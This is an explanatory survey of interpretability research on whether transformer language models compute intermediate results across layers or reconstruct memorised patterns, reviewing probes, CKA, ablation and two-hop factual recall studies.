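# Multi-step reasoning or pattern reconstruction in language models: evidence for internal stages and its limits

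## What counts as multi-step reasoning inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After training on very large collections of writing, these networks answer many questions that a person would work through in steps, such as who the mother of a song's singer is, or whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. The network may compute intermediate results and build the answer from them, or it may produce the answer from associations formed in training, without any intermediate result. A correct answer isn't enough to show which happened, so researchers have looked inside the network. One proposal is to search for ordered stages, in which the relevant facts appear before the network applies a rule to them.

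### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and much later work has adopted their description. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. They call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Gaperon, the smaller model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026),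 has 32, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions: a head gives each position up to the current one a weight, and adds a weighted mix of what it reads there to the current hidden state. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position's hidden state separately. For a hidden state x, one layer therefore does this, leaving out some rescaling:

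x′ = x + attention(x and the states at earlier positions)

x_new = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP matters for questions about facts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the MLP as a key-value memory. Each unit responds to some pattern in the hidden state by adding its own fixed vector to the sum. A unit that responds to a pattern representing a singer could therefore add a vector representing the singer's family.

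After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input, and any computation that needs the whole question has to finish there.

Internal steps are possible because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. A result written at one layer therefore stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it.

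### Steps across layers and steps in text

A forward pass is one run through all the layers of a model, and it produces one token. Within that pass, later layers can use what earlier layers computed. Latent reasoning means carrying out steps of this kind in hidden states, without writing them out. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) gives a clear, small example, in which a network trained to find paths in tree diagrams moves up the tree one level per layer. The number of layers limits how many such steps can follow one another.

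Models can also take steps in text. Each token the model emits joins the input, where the next forward pass can read it. Intermediate results written before the answer are called a chain of thought. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single forward pass can run a fixed sequence of operations but cannot continue for as long as a particular input requires. Written steps remove that limit. In an idealised analysis the paper cites, a transformer that may write t(n) steps on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

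A model may write down a step that plays no part in producing its answer, and its hidden states may contain a result that never appears in the text. Evidence about written steps is therefore weak evidence about internal steps, and vice versa.

### Three routes to one answer

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which a model should complete with "Lula". A person who didn't already know the answer would combine two facts: the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, and Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula. This is called a two-hop question, and Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity.

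A model could produce "Lula" because its training text contained that sentence, or one close to it, and the weights reproduce the ending. It could also use a shortcut. If many pages about the song mention Lula, training can link "Superstition" and "mother" directly to her name, without the model ever identifying the singer. Or the model could compose the two facts. The hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" would then represent Stevie Wonder, and later layers would use that representation to look up his mother.

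The output is the same word each time. No count of correct answers to this one prompt, however high, separates the routes.

A model performs multi-step inference when it computes intermediate results and its answer causally depends on them. Composition is one example. In pattern reconstruction, the model produces the answer from associations learned in pretraining, without computing those intermediate results. The clearest case is reproducing a memorised sentence. Another is using a shortcut, a learned link from part of the question directly to the answer that skips a required step.

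The definition of inference needs its causal clause because a model might represent the bridge entity without using it to reach the answer. For example, it might represent Stevie Wonder on reading the song title but produce "Lula" by the shortcut. Yang and colleagues allow for something like this when they note that the pathway they look for need not be the one that largely determines the output.

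### Two meanings of "retrieval"

Studies in this area use "retrieval" for two different operations, so their findings can appear to agree when they don't. Retrieval from weights means recalling a fact stored in the model's parameters during training. The "Superstition" prompt requires recalling two such facts. Retrieval from the prompt means picking out relevant statements from the input. Yang and colleagues give a version of the question that requires only this second operation, because the prompt first states that Lula is Stevie Wonder's mother and that Stevie Wonder is the singer.

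*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes "memory heads" that retrieve knowledge related to the problem from the model's weights. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) describes heads that retrieve information from the prompt, and it attributes stored knowledge to the MLPs. The two operations may well use different mechanisms. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that tasks relying on stored knowledge and tasks relying on the prompt activate different heads in all but one of the models tested.

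A test that relies on facts stored in a model's weights may not distinguish inference from reconstruction, because the model may also have memorised the compound answer. An experimenter can rule this out by inventing facts and putting them in the prompt, but success then doesn't show whether the model can chain facts that it has to recall.

### The stage hypothesis

Rule application means using a general rule or relation to derive a new statement from retrieved facts. The stage hypothesis holds that a model retrieves the facts an answer needs before it applies the rule, and that its conclusion depends on those facts. Without the claim of dependence, the hypothesis would describe only the order in which a researcher can detect the facts and the conclusion in the network.

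"Before" can refer to at least three orderings. If it refers to layers, the facts should become available in earlier layers than the conclusion. If it refers to token positions, the facts should appear at earlier tokens, such as the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and the conclusion should form at the end of the prompt. If it refers to written steps, the model should state the facts and then draw the conclusion in later text. A model could satisfy any one of these predictions and violate the other two.

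In an early account of internal stages, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that models find the useful statements in the prompt in the bottom layers and then reason step by step in the layers above. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, based the division on the model's written output. They treat whatever a model answers at once as knowledge retrieval, and the adjustment it makes by writing out a chain of thought as reasoning. They measure reasoning as the accuracy with written working minus the accuracy without it. They also assign knowledge to lower layers and reasoning to higher ones. Their subtraction counts everything that happens before the model writes as retrieval, so a model that silently combined two facts would get no credit for reasoning.

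More recent work states the layer version more cautiously or divides the layers differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, cite earlier evidence that lower and middle layers often hold factual associations and that upper layers matter for some multi-step computations. From this they hypothesize only that retrieval-heavy and computation-heavy tasks may produce different patterns across layers, and they explicitly do not claim that each function has a fixed place. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, describe another layout, in which outer layers preserve and route the input and middle layers form the abstract rule. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 did not show the expected order of information-gathering in early layers and rule application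 in later ones.

Two-hop questions also fit the hypothesis less neatly than logic problems do. Given "Tom is a cat" and "all cats are mammals", a model can collect both statements and then combine them. With "Superstition", it cannot look up the mother until it has identified the singer, so we should expect it to retrieve one fact to find the bridge entity (the singer) and then a second fact about him. If factual recall happened only in the lower layers, the second lookup would come too late in the stack to succeed. A strict division into a fact stage and a rule stage therefore predicts that models will struggle with the questions researchers most often use to test for internal steps.

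### Where inference and reconstruction part ways

The output alone cannot show which account is right, so testing them requires a change for which they predict different results. The most direct change is to the intermediate result. Suppose an experimenter replaces the model's internal representation of Stevie Wonder with that of another singer and leaves the prompt alone. If the model composes, the answer should become the other singer's mother. If it reproduces a sentence or uses a shortcut, the answer should stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the representation of the singer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a test of this form on the capital of the state containing Dallas.

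Another test is to ask a model to combine two facts that never appear together in its training data. A model that composes facts should be able to answer if it has learned each one separately, and it could not get the answer from a memorised sentence or a shortcut. The test is hard to run because the experimenter has to establish that the combination is absent from training data that may be enormous or secret.

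The reconstruction account also implies that accuracy should rise with the number of times the song and the mother appear together in the training text, whereas under inference accuracy should depend on how often each single fact appears. Some dependence on frequency is compatible with both accounts, because a model stores rare facts poorly and multi-step inference will tend to fail if it relies on a poorly stored fact. A frequency effect counts against inference only if accuracy rises with the frequency of the pairing when the frequency of each separate fact is held constant.

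These differences matter in practice. Yang and colleagues point out that if models recall complex facts whole, a model in which engineers correct a base fact will still give its old answers to questions that combine that fact with others.

### Why the contrast is a matter of degree

Everything a trained model does comes from its training, including any general procedure it has. The habit of identifying a described person before looking up that person's mother is a pattern learned from text, just as the string "Lula" is. But the procedure also works for singers and mothers who never appeared together in that text, and it uses an intermediate result.

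Many cases fall between carrying out the procedure and recalling a memorised sentence. A model might compose facts about famous musicians but use shortcuts for other subjects. It might also do both at once. Yang and colleagues expect predictions to combine several pathways, from matching words that often occur together to multi-hop reasoning, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexisted in the Dallas answer. Wang and colleagues place tasks on a continuum based on how much a model has to transform the available information. The useful question is therefore how much a particular model's answer depends on the computed intermediate result.

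Nwadike and colleagues use different definitions, meant for people who design tests. They define memorisation as near-exact reproduction of a token sequence the model has seen, which usually fails when the wording changes. Comprehension is association between tokens that survives paraphrase but involves no step-by-step search. Reasoning is a search from the concepts in the input to those in the output through intermediate concepts. They write it as a series of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, which ends when some condition on the input and the current state is met. Both the next operation and when the series stops must depend on the intermediate states.

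By that standard, the "Superstition" question hardly involves reasoning, even for a model that composes, because two lookups in a fixed order require no search and no decision about when to stop. Multi-step inference is thus a weaker notion than reasoning in their sense, and evidence for it would not show that a model can search. They also observe that whether a question requires reasoning can depend on the model's exposure to similar ones. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may answer the next one from familiarity, so the wording of a question is not enough to determine what it tests.

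The public debate has mostly been about written steps. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described researchers who agree that reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before they answer, achieve remarkable results, but disagree about why. That May, an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepts the achievement but suspects that such models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written steps help because they add text to the input that makes a good answer more likely, and their meaning may be incidental. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI believes the model reasons as a human would, and attributes one well-known critical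 result to a quirk of models that are now obsolete. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the written text improves accuracy but doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google cares less about whether a system's behavior is called reasoning than about whether the system applies an algorithm reliably.

Kambhampati uses "retrieval" more broadly than either sense above, to include the reassembly of whole stretches of reasoning-like text. His hypothesis also leaves open how the layers produce the right answer if the words of a chain of thought are incidental. They may compose intermediate results or reconstruct patterns. Success on hard problems does not settle this either, although a model is unlikely to be reproducing a stored answer where no solution existed to store.

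### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity, such as whether a statement in the prompt is relevant to the question. Researchers train it on activity from one set of inputs and test it on activity from another. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens requires no training. It skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate hidden state, which shows which tokens are already likely at that point. If "Stevie" ranks high in a middle layer at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", the state probably represents the bridge entity. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two refinements. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses a layer's average effect on the final layer.

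In activation patching, a researcher changes the model's computation by copying a hidden state or a component's output from one run into another, then measures how the answer changes. For example, the researcher might copy a state from a run that asks for the mother of the singer of "Thriller" into a run that asks the same about "Superstition". If the answer shifts towards the mother of the singer of "Thriller", the copied state carried something the answer depends on.

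In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then check whether the model's answer gets worse. They combine ablation with patching to search for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeroing an output can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

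## Reading the order of steps from attention and hidden states

Hou and colleagues based their 2023 account of internal stages on MechanisticProbe, a probe applied to a model's attention weights. Their method shows how much a researcher has to assume to infer an order of steps from those weights.

### Reasoning trees and the probing score

A reasoning tree is a diagram of how the correct answer follows from the statements in a prompt. Suppose the prompt includes "Erin is cold", "If someone is cold then they are rough", and some irrelevant statements, and the question is whether Erin is rough. The fact about Erin goes at the bottom of the tree, at height 0, and the rule goes above it, at height 1. The irrelevant statements are left out. To recover the tree from attention, the probe has to separate useful statements from useless ones (selection) and then determine the height of each useful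 one.

Hou and colleagues applied this to two models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to find the k-th smallest number in a list of 16, with a separate copy for each k from 1 to 8. In the tree for this task, the k smallest numbers are at the bottom and the k-th smallest is the root. To find the third smallest number, for example, a model following the tree would pick out the three smallest and then take the largest of those. The researchers also tested LLaMA 7B, a larger model, on two sets of English questions, with four worked examples in the prompt. ProofWriter problems ask whether a statement is true or false given a list of facts and rules. ARC contains multiple-choice questions from school science exams, about 1,000 of which have annotated reasoning trees.

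LLaMA produces millions of attention weights for a 100-token prompt, far too many to probe directly. For GPT-2, the researchers kept only the attention from the last token, averaged over the heads in each layer. For LLaMA, they treated each statement as a unit and kept one number per layer for the attention between that statement and the question. They wanted a probe too simple to solve the problems itself, so they chose a nearest-neighbour classifier. It has no weights to train. It stores labelled examples and gives each new case the most common label among the closest stored examples.

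Such a classifier can score well by luck or because of the layout of the prompt. The researchers therefore ran it a second time on a randomly initialised copy of the model, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of the classifier's picks that are correct with the share of correct cases that it picks, and averaged this over the classes. The probing score is then

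score = (F1 on the real model − F1 on the random model) / (1 − F1 on the random model)

If F1 is 0.90 on the real model and 0.50 on the random one, the score is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, meaning that training has closed four-fifths of the gap between the baseline and perfect classification. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Selection first, height later

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 could not do the number task, and the probe recovered little of the tree from its attention. Selection scores ranged from about 6 to 26, and height scores never exceeded 21. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 answered between 91% and 99.6% of the lists correctly, with selection scores of 77 to 94 and height scores of 88 to 98. Hou and colleagues also gave the probe attention from only the first layer, then the first two layers, and so on. The selection score was already high after the first few layers, but the height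 score stayed low until layer 10 of 12. The researchers concluded that the bottom layers find the k smallest numbers and the top layers choose among them.

LLaMA's curves followed a similar order but at different depths. On both ProofWriter and ARC, the selection score levelled off by layer 2, while the height score kept climbing until the middle layers. Statements at height 0 also became identifiable in earlier layers than those at height 1. The stage hypothesis predicts this pattern if "before" refers to layers.

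The researchers then made the number task harder, with lists of 64 numbers and k as high as 32. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 15%. The selection score stayed above 30, but the height score dropped to 0 when k reached about 20. A model could fail this way if it finds the small numbers and picks the right one in separate operations, and only the second stops working.

Attention can carry information that a model never uses, so they also removed heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2. Some heads focused on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, wherever they appeared in the list, while others focused on particular positions. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on rank greatly reduced accuracy, but removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference.

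The evidence for LLaMA is only correlational. Across 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems, accuracy correlated with both probing scores, at 0.71 for the height score and 0.27 for the selection score. Higher height scores also went with greater stability. When the researchers negated one irrelevant statement, which should not change the answer, accuracy fell by around 10% on problems with height scores under 70 and rose by around 4% on problems with high ones.

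### Where the stage reading is weak

The ProofWriter trees had a depth of at most 1, so the order of steps has only two positions. Hou and colleagues restricted the depth because deeper problems can be solved by different valid routes, which give different trees. If Erin is cold, cold people are rough and rough people are white, a model can work forward from Erin, or it can first merge the two rules into "cold people are white". The restriction removed this ambiguity, but it also removed any chance to see a chain of several steps unfold.

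With a single rule, the facts are at height 0 and the rule is at height 1, so height also matches the kind of statement. A probe that can tell facts from conditionals using attention will therefore score well on height, even if the model has not combined any statements. The random baseline doesn't rule this out, because a trained model may well attend differently to sentences that begin with "If" in any context. The number task doesn't have this problem, since all its statements are numbers.

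The selection results are harder to square with the claim. As the researchers added irrelevant statements to the ProofWriter prompts, LLaMA's selection score nearly vanished and its accuracy hardly suffered:

| Statements in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Selection score | Height score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 83.8 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 77.6 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 77.9 |
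| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 80.0 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |

With 24 statements, the classifier's F1 for selection was 0.53 on LLaMA and 0.48 on the random model. A fine-tuned LLaMA answered every problem correctly even though its selection score was only 17. On ARC, the selection score was above 96, but the model answered only about 56% of the questions correctly.

One explanation is that LLaMA does select the right statements, but through a few heads whose contribution disappears when attention is averaged over all heads, which Hou and colleagues list as a limitation. Another is that the model reaches its answer without the kind of selection the tree describes. The scores don't show which is right. With 20 statements, the curve levels off at a score of about 11, so the plateau at layer 2 means only that the little the probe can read about selection is readable early, not that the model has finished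 selecting by then.

The layer numbers also need careful interpretation because the researchers removed the attention in LLaMA's top 13 layers for ProofWriter, and in its top 15 for ARC, before probing. They first checked that accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the model has moved whatever information it needs between positions by about layer 19. But removing the attention also means that the probe could not have found anything in those upper layers.

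The head-removal test covered only GPT-2, fine-tuned solely on the number task. It shows that a task about the size of numbers needs the heads that respond to size, but a network that found the k-th smallest number in one operation would need them too. Testing the stages would require changing which numbers the early layers select and checking whether the later choice follows. Samples that happened to contain harder problems could have lowered both accuracy and the height score, producing the correlation of 0.71.

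### Comparing layers by similarity

Later work asked a broader question, whether retrieval and rule use happen at different depths across many kinds of task. Two of these studies rely on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two sets of hidden states arrange the same inputs. A researcher runs the inputs through the network under two conditions, subtracts the average state from each set, and makes a table for each condition of how similar every pair of inputs is. With K_X and K_Y as the two tables,

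CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries in K_X and K_Y) / (‖K_X‖ × ‖K_Y‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are four inputs and each hidden state is a single number. One set of states is 1, 1, −1, −1 and another is 10, 10, −10, −10. Both group the first two inputs together and the last two together, so the CKA between them is 1 despite the difference in scale. A third set, 1, −1, 1, −1, groups the first input with the third, and its CKA with either of the others is 0.

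In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (July 2025), Yang and colleagues used CKA to compare each layer of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B under a fast-thinking prompt with the same layer under a slow-thinking prompt. The fast prompt told the model to output a single letter without reasoning, and the slow prompt told it to work through the problem at length. For both layer outputs and attention, similarity held steady through the lower layers and declined in the higher ones. On this basis, they place retrieval in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones.

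The measurement doesn't support a claim that strong. The study computed CKA only on the question's tokens, so that the two conditions would be comparable. A model processes those tokens before it writes anything, so the comparison included none of the written reasoning. The conditions differed in the instruction placed before the question. The curves show that an instruction changes how a model represents a question, and that the change grows with depth. Almost any two instructions would probably produce this pattern, because the question's tokens can take in more information from the preceding text at each layer. Comparing two differently worded fast prompts would have shown how much of the decline in CKA is due to reasoning, but the study has no such control.

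Zhang and colleagues used CKA differently in March 2026. They wrote short sequences that follow an abstract pattern, such as ABBA, in two vocabularies with no words in common ("cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil"). If a layer represents the pattern separately from the words, its states for the two vocabularies should be arranged similarly, and CKA should be high. In Qwen3-8B, CKA peaked in the middle layers.

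Part of that peak could come from sequence length. The CKA test included both three-word and four-word patterns, so a layer that represented only length would also align across vocabularies. The researchers controlled for this in a second test, which used six four-word patterns. Each prompt gave two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third example. They trained a linear probe to identify the pattern from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers. A matching probe for the last visible word did worse at about the same depth, so the layers with the most information about the pattern had less information about the particular words.

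This transfer is better evidence for an abstract rule than anything in the fast-and-slow comparison, since a probe that relied on particular words could not transfer. It is still far from showing multi-step inference, because recognising ABBA requires detecting which words repeat and involves no stored facts. There were also only 20 sequences per pattern in each vocabulary.

### Removing layers and heads

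Ablation gives causal evidence on the same question. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on different tasks. In key-value retrieval, a model must return the value paired with a given key, and the pairs are normally in the prompt. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on this task by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later one had almost no effect. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the middle and deep layers mattered. The largest drops for Qwen3-8B exceeded 50 points, and the layers that stood out included 6, 23 and 35.

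This appears to support the "low then high" account with causal evidence, but Song and colleagues also found that the depth a model seems to need depends on how its answers are scored. When they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, only the earliest layers mattered. When the model had to generate its answer as text, the middle and deeper layers mattered as well. Song and colleagues scored key-value retrieval by probability and GSM8K by generation, so those two tasks also differ in scoring method, which changed the result on MMLU.

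The length of the solutions probably adds to the effect, since a written solution to a GSM8K problem can run to hundreds of tokens. If removing a layer spoiled only one token in 200 on average, about 63% of 200-token solutions would contain at least one spoiled token. Not every spoiled token ruins an answer, but enough of them could to make a layer with a minor role in producing fluent text look essential to reasoning.

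Their results allow a fairer comparison between two tasks scored by probability on the same model. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, depended only on the early layers. Scores on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, fell by up to 6 or 8 points when early layers were missing, with some losses from missing middle layers too. The mathematical task therefore depended on later layers than the commonsense task did, though only as far as the middle of the network.

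Other results in the paper also suggest that the last layers are not always the most important. When Llama 3.1 8B solved GSM8K problems with a written chain of thought, the damage was worst in the shallow and middle layers, where it reached 60 points or more. The same was true of a version distilled from (trained to imitate) the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Removing certain single heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, its last layer, lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing the most important heads at layers 12, 18 and 30 of the distilled Llama lowered it by roughly 3, 1.5 and 0.8 points. A bottleneck in the final layer seems to be a feature of one model, and it may have as much to do with producing output as with reasoning.

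Zhang and colleagues used ablation to support the "middle" account. They ranked attention heads by how they interact while a model generates solutions to GSM8K problems. They recorded the size of each head's output at every step, then estimated, for each pair of heads, how much information about the next step is available only from both heads together and how much either head supplies alone. They called heads that score higher on the first measure composition-oriented, and these were most concentrated in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. Heads that score higher on the second, which they called preservation-oriented, were more common in the outer layers.

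They then removed heads from Gemma 3 12B in different orders and tested it on GSM8K. Accuracy fell furthest when the composition-oriented heads went first, less when the order was random, and least when the preservation-oriented heads went first. The comparison with random order shows that the ranking picks out heads of more than average importance. They also skipped whole layers, or subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer. Disturbing the middle layers changed the later layers' updates the most.

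The role of the composition-oriented heads is less clear. The ranking reduces each head to one number per step and draws on 10 questions. The researchers measured the effect of removing heads only on GSM8K, so the same heads might be just as important for reciting capitals or translating a sentence. They also did not check whether removing these heads makes the representation of ABBA disappear, which would have connected the two parts of their argument. The skipped-layer tests measure how much later activity changes, but a large change does not necessarily make the answer worse.

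The location of the middle stage also varies by model. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the composition-oriented region began early and ended around the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of head alternated through the intermediate layers, and in Gemma the pattern was broad and noisy. The results from all five models are consistent with composition-oriented heads not being concentrated in the outermost layers, but a more precise claim about where the middle stage lies would fit only some of the models.

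### When a probe can first tell

Two studies from late 2026 directly compared retrieval tasks with reasoning tasks, using controls that earlier work lacked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (October 2026) pre-registered their test, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before they saw the results. They predicted that a probe would become informative at an earlier layer for factual questions than for mathematical ones.

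Their probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's answers to a question would disagree more than usual, not to detect facts or rules. To measure disagreement, they sampled 10 answers to each question and compared how much they differed in meaning. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen inconsistent question above a randomly chosen consistent one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The onset is the shallowest depth at which the probe reaches 0.65.

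They ran this on five Qwen2.5 models with six sets of questions, three factual and three mathematical. In the pre-registered test, which examined five depths, the onset came on average 13.6 percentage points of depth later for mathematical questions than for factual ones, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.3. This narrowly met their criterion. An exact permutation test gave p = 0.052, and leaving out two results from GSM8K cut the gap to about 6 points.

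After seeing the first result, they designed and ran a finer sweep of 21 depths. The average onset in this sweep was at 7% of depth for factual questions and 28% for mathematical ones (permutation test, p = 0.004). Taken alone, these figures look like good support for early retrieval and later reasoning.

A much simpler classifier undermines that reading. It uses only the words of the question, weighted by how rare they are, and has no access to the model. In 9 of the 11 factual cases, it predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe did at its onset. Ghosh and colleagues therefore do not treat the early onsets as evidence that the network has computed anything about recall by that depth.

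The detailed results suggest that the wording of the questions may also explain much of the gap. In all 11 cases where the word-only classifier scored above 0.72, two of them mathematical, the probe's onset was at 5% of depth. In all five cases where the classifier scored below 0.64, the onset was at 30% or deeper. The hardest mathematics problems in the study had onsets of 5% to 15%, earlier than the 30% to 60% for GSM8K's grade-school problems. This order is easier to explain if the probe succeeds early whenever a question's vocabulary reveals how consistent the answers will be than if onset marks the depth at which reasoning begins.

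Wang and colleagues, in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026), first surveyed 24 benchmarks. They recorded how widely Qwen2.5-7B spread its attention at each layer, and what share of the numbers in its hidden states was close to zero, both at the last token of the question. The benchmarks differed visibly in the lower layers. When the same ending, "Answer:", was added to every prompt, these differences shrank, and the new ranking of the benchmarks correlated with the old one at only 0.37. Much of the apparent difference had come from how each benchmark's questions ended. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly on the lower-layer measure with or without the added ending.

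They then trained probes to predict the letter of the correct option from the hidden state just before the model answers. They tested three models from different families on two knowledge benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. On the knowledge benchmarks, probe accuracy rose steadily through the middle and late layers. On the reasoning benchmarks, probe accuracy in two of the models stayed close to the baseline of always guessing the most common letter. In the third, Qwen, it began to rise at around layer 20 of 28 and peaked at 0.46 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and at 0.35 on MathQA, against baselines of 0.28 and 0.24.

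The two groups of benchmarks came with different prompt templates, which could have produced the contrast, so the researchers ran every benchmark under both. The reasoning template drew more attention to its own instructions, but the knowledge benchmarks had more readable answers under either template. The contrast between these four benchmarks is therefore better controlled than most in this literature, although the researchers tested only two templates.

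Its meaning is less clear. A probe can detect an answer only if the model has already computed it, and a model that needs written steps to solve a MathQA problem may not have computed one before it starts writing. The wrong options may also affect the result. Wang and colleagues found that the models' representations of correct and incorrect answers were more alike on the reasoning benchmarks, and suggest that the wrong options there are often close to correct. They did no ablation or patching experiments, and they present their results as associations.

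### Low, middle or high

Most of these studies place something like retrieval earlier than something like reasoning, but they disagree about what the upper layers do. Yang and colleagues put reasoning there, while Zhang and colleagues put it in the middle layers and say the upper layers prepare the next token. Hou and colleagues' results fit both views, since tree height became readable at layer 10 of 12 in GPT-2 but in the middle layers of LLaMA. Wang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that upper layers matter for multi-step computation, which fits the GPT-2 result but not the LLaMA one.

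Differences in measurement can explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues probed what each layer adds to the hidden state, so their measure peaks where the network writes the information and falls afterwards. Wang and colleagues probed the whole hidden state, which accumulates what earlier layers wrote, so their curves can keep rising towards the last layers. The two groups also looked for different things, one for a rule and the other for a final answer. A model that forms a rule in its middle layers and applies it shortly afterwards would produce both results. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of an instruction, which would grow with depth under either account.

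The same reasoning makes the agreement about early retrieval less impressive. The key-value task and ProofWriter test retrieval from the prompt, and early layers appear important for the key-value task, at least under one scoring method. The factual questions that Ghosh and colleagues used require retrieval from the weights, and the early signal there may lie in the words of the question. When Wang and colleagues looked for the retrieved answer itself, it emerged in the middle and late layers, where the "low then high" account would place reasoning.

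Differences in measurement can't explain all the variation, because models also differ under the same measure. Song and colleagues scored GSM8K by generation for both Qwen and Llama and found that different layers were critical. Even within Llama, the critical layers changed between set-ups. It therefore seems unlikely that the stages fall in the same layers in all transformers. They could still follow a consistent order within a given model and task, but none of these studies located the facts, the rule and the conclusion in the same model on the same questions and then altered the facts to see whether the conclusion changed.

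## Changing the intermediate fact in two-hop recall

Two-hop questions allow a more direct test than comparisons between layers, because the researcher knows what the intermediate result should be. In the "Superstition" example, the researcher can look for Stevie Wonder in the hidden states, strengthen or replace that representation, and see whether the answer changes. The way models recall a single fact suggests why the second lookup might be difficult.

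### How a model recalls one fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They studied GPT-2 (a 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly.

The experiments used attention knockout, which stops one token position from attending to another over a chosen range of layers. If the answer becomes less likely, the model was using that connection in those layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect appearing in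 earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

By then the subject's hidden state contains much more than the subject's name. Applying the logit lens to GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" gave tokens such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens for a subject were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about it. Zeroing the early MLPs lowered this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%. Geva and colleagues describe this process as enrichment, in which the early MLPs add many facts about the subject before the model selects the relevant one.

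Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the fact that the prompt asks for. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLPs. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads were not just copying its top token. When the researchers gave the heads an early, unenriched version of the subject, extraction fell by up to half.

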